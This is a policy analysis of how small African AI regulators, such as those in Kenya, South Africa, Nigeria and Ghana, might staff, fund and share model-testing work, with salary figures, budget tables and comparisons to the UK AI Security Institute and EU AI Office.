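Kenya is the only African member of a network of government bodies that work on testing AI, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. The other nine members include the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK Government, it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it.

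The network's new name suits its work, since its members have published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated testing, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. A Kenyan agency could use these practices instead of inventing its own, and its staff would know whom to ask when a test gave a strange result. That would be a saving for a small agency, but only if Kenya pays someone to run the tests.

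Membership of the network is not known to give Kenya access to unreleased models or to other members' confidential results, and the network has no evident power over developers. Britain was already coordinating it when the United States, which founded it, asked American companies to keep new models from British testers. Membership did not prevent that, so it is unlikely to get Kenya access to a developer's models.

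Kenya could still use its seat to bargain. It could ask the EU, a fellow member, for a confidentiality arrangement. It could also offer to test released models in Swahili for the other members in return for early warning of serious faults in models that Kenyans use.

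## Which staff should a small AI agency hire first?

Most of a small AI agency's first hires should be lawyers and investigators, but it needs an engineer from the start, because lawyers alone can't judge a developer's technical claims. With a budget the size of South Africa's data protection programme, R22.4 million (about $1.3 million), an agency could afford about 11 specialists. If it could find enough of them, it could afford about 70 with a budget the size of the whole regulator's, R140.3 million ($8.3 million).

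### What specialists cost

South Africa's National Consumer Commission offers investigators R487,197 a year before benefits, according to its job advert *Investigator* (2026). Applicants need three years' experience and either a law degree or a diploma in forensic auditing. Senior lawyers and investigators are usually on level 11 of the public pay scale, which pays R932,292, according to a South African government vacancy circular (2026). Security specialists can cost more. The Information Regulator's *Senior Manager Security Compromise and Technology Safeguards* (2026) offers R1,266,714, about $75,000, for a manager to lead its work on data breaches.

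Private employers don't obviously pay technical staff more than this. Data scientists earn R440,000 to R600,000 a year, according to figures from the recruitment site Pnet in BusinessTech's *Salaries in South Africa in 2026*. TechCentral gave a wider range for 2025, reaching R1.2 million for the most experienced. The median machine learning engineer in Cape Town earns R550,000 and the top quarter earn R1 million or more, according to Payscale's *Average Machine Learning Engineer with Machine Learning Skills Salary in Cape Town* (2026).

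These figures seem to contradict Tlakula, the regulator's chair, who blames private-sector pay for its staff losses. She may still be right about the people who leave. The breach manager needs a computing degree, a security qualification and five years in middle management, and someone with all three could probably earn more than the average engineer. The salary guides also have no figures for privacy lawyers. An engineer who can test frontier models may be able to earn a foreign salary by working for a foreign company from Cape Town.

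South Africa's Information Regulator does not pay extra for scarce technical skills. Its adverts *Senior Cybersecurity Specialist* (2024) and *Senior Legal Officer* (2024) both offered R811,560.

### What the two budgets buy

The example below sets aside half of each budget for a head, support staff, offices, litigation and computing. It uses the public salaries above and adds 30 per cent to the investigator's basic pay for benefits, for a total of about R633,000. It assumes a machine learning engineer costs as much as the breach manager. Each team is one possible mix of staff.

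| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Total | R22.4 million | R140.3 million |
| Head, support staff and offices (30%) | R6.7 million | R42.1 million |
| Litigation (10%) | R2.2 million | R14.0 million |
| Computing and access to models (10%) | R2.2 million | R14.0 million |
| Left for specialists (50%) | R11.2 million | R70.2 million |
| Lawyers | 2 | 14 |
| Investigators | 4 | 26 |
| Security specialists | 2 | 12 |
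| Machine learning engineers | 3 | 20 |
| All specialists | 11 | 72 |

The small agency would be financially fragile. Losing one court case with a R1 million bill would use almost half of its litigation money. Paying its head R2.4 million, the salary in the Information Regulator's *Detailed Advert for the position of the CEO* (2026), would use more than a third of the money for support staff and offices.

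Even 11 specialists may be an overestimate. South Africa's regulator spends 59 per cent of its budget on administration, including legal and computing services, and another 13 per cent on public education. If the small agency divided its budget the same way, it would have R6.2 million left for its core work, enough for six specialists.

The same R22.4 million would pay for many more specialists inside an existing regulator. If the host already had a head, an accounts department and an office, the AI unit could spend R17.9 million on specialists and employ 18. The host would have to cover some extra costs.

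Rising salaries would soon make either arrangement harder to afford. South Africa raised public salaries on levels 1 to 12 by 4 per cent in April 2026, and its wage agreement guarantees a rise of at least 4 per cent the following year, according to DPSA's *Implementation of PSCBC Resolution 1 of 2025 on the Salary Adjustment* (2026), a letter from the public service department. If the small agency's budget stayed the same and all its salaries rose by 4 per cent each year, it could not afford all 11 specialists after the second rise.

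### The British and European teams

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. The small agency would have five, counting its security specialists, and the large one 32. In a 2026 job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the institute describes itself as the world's "largest and best-funded" team of its kind. This comparison covers only headcount because the sources used here don't give current budgets or salaries for the institute or the EU's AI Office.

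Testing takes skilled staff a lot of time. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, describes four of the institute's experts trying to trick one chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. Testing one model for this one danger used more people than the small agency has on its whole machine learning team.

In 2024 the European Commission expected the EU's AI Office to need about 100 people, with 80 recruited from elsewhere and 20 transferred from within the Commission (Euronews, 2024). By 2026 the office had more than 140, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

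The two units that enforce the rules had 71 people between them in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The large South African budget would pay for 72 specialists, so a middle-income country could match the EU's enforcement team in number for about $8 million a year. Finding 20 engineers who can test frontier models would be harder, and a small country may not have them at any salary it can pay. The AI Office also has a panel of 60 independent experts to advise it.

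The European Commission plans to add about 40 contract staff to the two units in 2027, if its budget allows. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists jobs for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. The technology specialists will develop and run tests of AI models, and will investigate suspected breaches alongside lawyers. A small agency could also have the same specialists work on both testing and enforcement.

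The Commission's hiring rules are a poorer model. First contracts last only one year, with extensions up to six, and applicants must be EU citizens. The citizenship rule, pressure to balance nationalities and a shortage of European experts have slowed recruitment, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Ghana and Kenya each have a much smaller pool of experts than the EU, so limiting technical jobs to citizens would do even more harm there.

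### Lawyers first or engineers first?

In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel argue for starting with scientists, because the office will struggle to attract other technical staff without a well-qualified lead scientific adviser. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser. A small agency is unlikely to attract someone of that standing, but the argument also applies to ordinary engineers, who may not want to join a team where nobody can review their work.

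Engineers can also find dangers that nobody has complained about. Before the agency issues an order, they can test whether a practice would cause the harm it suspects. South Africa's regulator did not do this in the school results case.

The four authorities' record favors hiring lawyers and investigators first. Most of the Kenyan office's known court defeats were over procedure, and its letters to Worldcoin's developer became important evidence in court. An engineer's finding that a model is dangerous achieves little if a court throws out the order over a procedural mistake.

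This record is biased towards lawyers, however, because data protection cases mostly depend on documents. None of the four authorities is known to have tested a frontier model, so their history can't show what an agency led by engineers would have achieved.

The table compares three teams that each fit within the small agency's R11.2 million for specialists.

| | Mostly lawyers and investigators | Mostly engineers | Mixed |
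|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Investigators | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Security specialists | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Machine learning engineers | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| All specialists | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Main strength | Complaints, orders and court cases | Testing released models | Some of each |
| Work left undone | Testing models and checking developers' technical claims | Most complaints, and more than one court case at a time | Testing many models, or running several large cases at once |

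A mixed team looks best for an agency that can issue orders. The agency should first hire a lawyer who has run cases against large companies, and then an engineer. Together they could decide what to demand from developers and what evidence an order would need. The agency could add investigators as complaints and incident reports arrive.

A paralegal would be a very useful early hire. The European Commission wants its paralegals to manage case files, track deadlines and check that staff follow procedure. In Kenya, someone doing this work might have kept the High Court from overturning several decisions, probably for less than a senior lawyer costs. Three engineers are too few to run a serious testing programme, so they should mainly read developers' documents, repeat a few important tests and tell investigators what to ask.

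Hiring priorities should be different if the agency can't issue orders or fines. Lawyers would have little to enforce, but engineers could still test products and advise ministries on what to buy.

### Paying more and keeping people longer

Some governments already have special pay scales for scarce professions. The South African government's *Public Service Vacancy Circular 20 of 2026* (2026) lists a soil scientist post on one of these scales at R791,604. That is less than the regulator pays a senior lawyer, so a special scale helps only if the government sets it high enough. The City of Cape Town, by contrast, advertises data engineering jobs at an average of R1.12 million a year, roughly double the national average, according to Indeed's *Data engineer salary in South Africa* (2026).

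In the worked example, a 50 per cent pay rise for one machine learning engineer would cost R633,000, as much as employing one investigator. Giving all three engineers that rise would therefore use up the money for three of the small agency's four investigators.

High turnover in the South African regulator's technical divisions is a reason to try special pay. But a larger pay budget has not solved the problem there, so money may not be enough. It would be safer to offer special pay first for one or two posts the agency has failed to fill. A government job can also offer benefits that engineers want. OfferZen's *2026 Salary and benefits report* (2026), a survey of more than 2,200 South African technology workers, found that the three most wanted benefits were bonuses, pensions and money for learning.

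Bonded training would make staff repay the cost of a course if they left within, say, two years. Tlakula's description of her regulator as a training ground supports the idea, since private employers now benefit from that training for free. But a bond is easy to buy out. If a course cost R200,000 and a bank offered R400,000 more a year, the extra pay would cover the debt in six months, before tax. The Nigerian commission has also lost trained staff to emigration, and it would have trouble collecting the money from someone in Canada. Short bonds on expensive courses are worth trying, but they won't make a poorly paid job attractive.

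### Borrowing people

Secondments would let an agency borrow staff it couldn't afford to hire. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, planned to take lawyers from private firms for six months from July 2026 and pay the firms a flat rate (*Secondment and placement opportunities for lawyers*). The European Banking Authority planned to have 19 or 20 seconded national experts among its 225 to 263 staff in 2026 (EBA 2025).

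South Africa's Information Regulator allows three months for a simple complaint and twelve for a complex one, so a lawyer seconded for six months might finish a simple case but would leave in the middle of a complex one. Secondees would be more useful for short, separate tasks, such as writing procedures or designing a test.

The first staff should come from universities, central banks and other regulators where possible. Nigeria's telecommunications regulator, for example, has a far larger wage bill than a small AI agency could expect, and could lend an engineer without much difficulty. A lawyer or engineer who expects to return to a company the agency supervises has a conflict of interest, as Nigeria's licensed compliance firms do.

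### Sharing the testing

A shared regional unit would build technical skill better than four small national teams. If Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa each contributed the cost of three engineers, about R3.8 million ($224,000) a year, the unit would have 12 engineers. They could test a model once for all four countries and check each other's work. Nigeria and South Africa, for example, both investigated WhatsApp's 2021 privacy policy and could have shared much of the factual work.

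Funding is the main risk. Kenya's treasury has been late in paying its data protection office, and a unit that depended on four treasuries could face delays from each of them. One country could host the unit and sell tests to the others under prepaid contracts, which would also avoid waiting for a treaty. The unit should hire on skill, without national quotas, because even informal balancing by nationality slows the EU's recruitment.

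Small agencies could also rely on foreign governments and independent evaluators to test for general dangers such as weapons and hacking, while their own engineers concentrate on local languages and uses. The data protection record gives some support for this, since Nigerians probably benefit from privacy controls that Meta built for stricter regulators elsewhere. But foreign results may not always be available, because even British testers can lose access to new American models.

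Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A small country could ask for copies of these audits instead of paying for its own. But its agency shouldn't trust private audits blindly, as Nigeria's data protection audits show, because nobody is known to check them routinely. One of the agency's engineers should repeat part of each important audit, and the law should give the agency access to the auditor's working papers. Some Kenyan companies couldn't afford accredited auditors, so any audit duty should apply only to large developers.

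### Charging developers

Fees could pay for a much larger team. If ten developers each paid R1 million (about $59,000) a year, a trivial amount for a frontier developer, the small agency could employ about ten more specialists and nearly double its expert staff.

Fees helped Nigeria's data protection commission build a large compliance system, but they may have drawn effort away from enforcement. An agency that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to avoid disputes with that developer. If ten developers paid the fees, the agency would lose the funding for one specialist whenever one of them left the country.

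Parliament could reduce this problem by setting the fee in law, collecting it through the treasury and guaranteeing the agency's budget for several years. The agency would then not lose income if it upset a developer. It should also be free to spend the money on investigators, unlike Kenya's data protection office, which needs government approval to use most of its registration income.

### AI tools for casework

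AI could help most with repetitive work. South Africa's regulator received more than 3,800 complaints in the last year. A tool that saved one hour on each would free about as much time as two investigators work in a year. It could translate complaints, summarise long filings and group complaints about one company, such as the Kenyan lender Whitepath, so staff could investigate them together.

A small agency should first set up a simple deadline calendar and reliable digital files. South Africa's regulator has no automated case management system and lists the inability to automate its work among its main risks. An AI assistant that can't find the documents would be of little use to such an agency.

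Investigators should still read the evidence and make the decisions themselves. A ruling that relied on a seriously mistaken AI summary would be easy to challenge in court. Time savings are also uncertain. In OfferZen's survey, half of developers said AI frees them for more strategic tasks, but this is their own estimate and concerns programming rather than legal work.

An AI agency has an extra reason to be careful, because it may supervise its own suppliers. Staff who put a confidential incident report into a chatbot could reveal one developer's secrets to another, or show a developer how the case against it was progressing. The agency could avoid this by running a downloadable model on its own computers, but one of its few engineers would have to maintain it.
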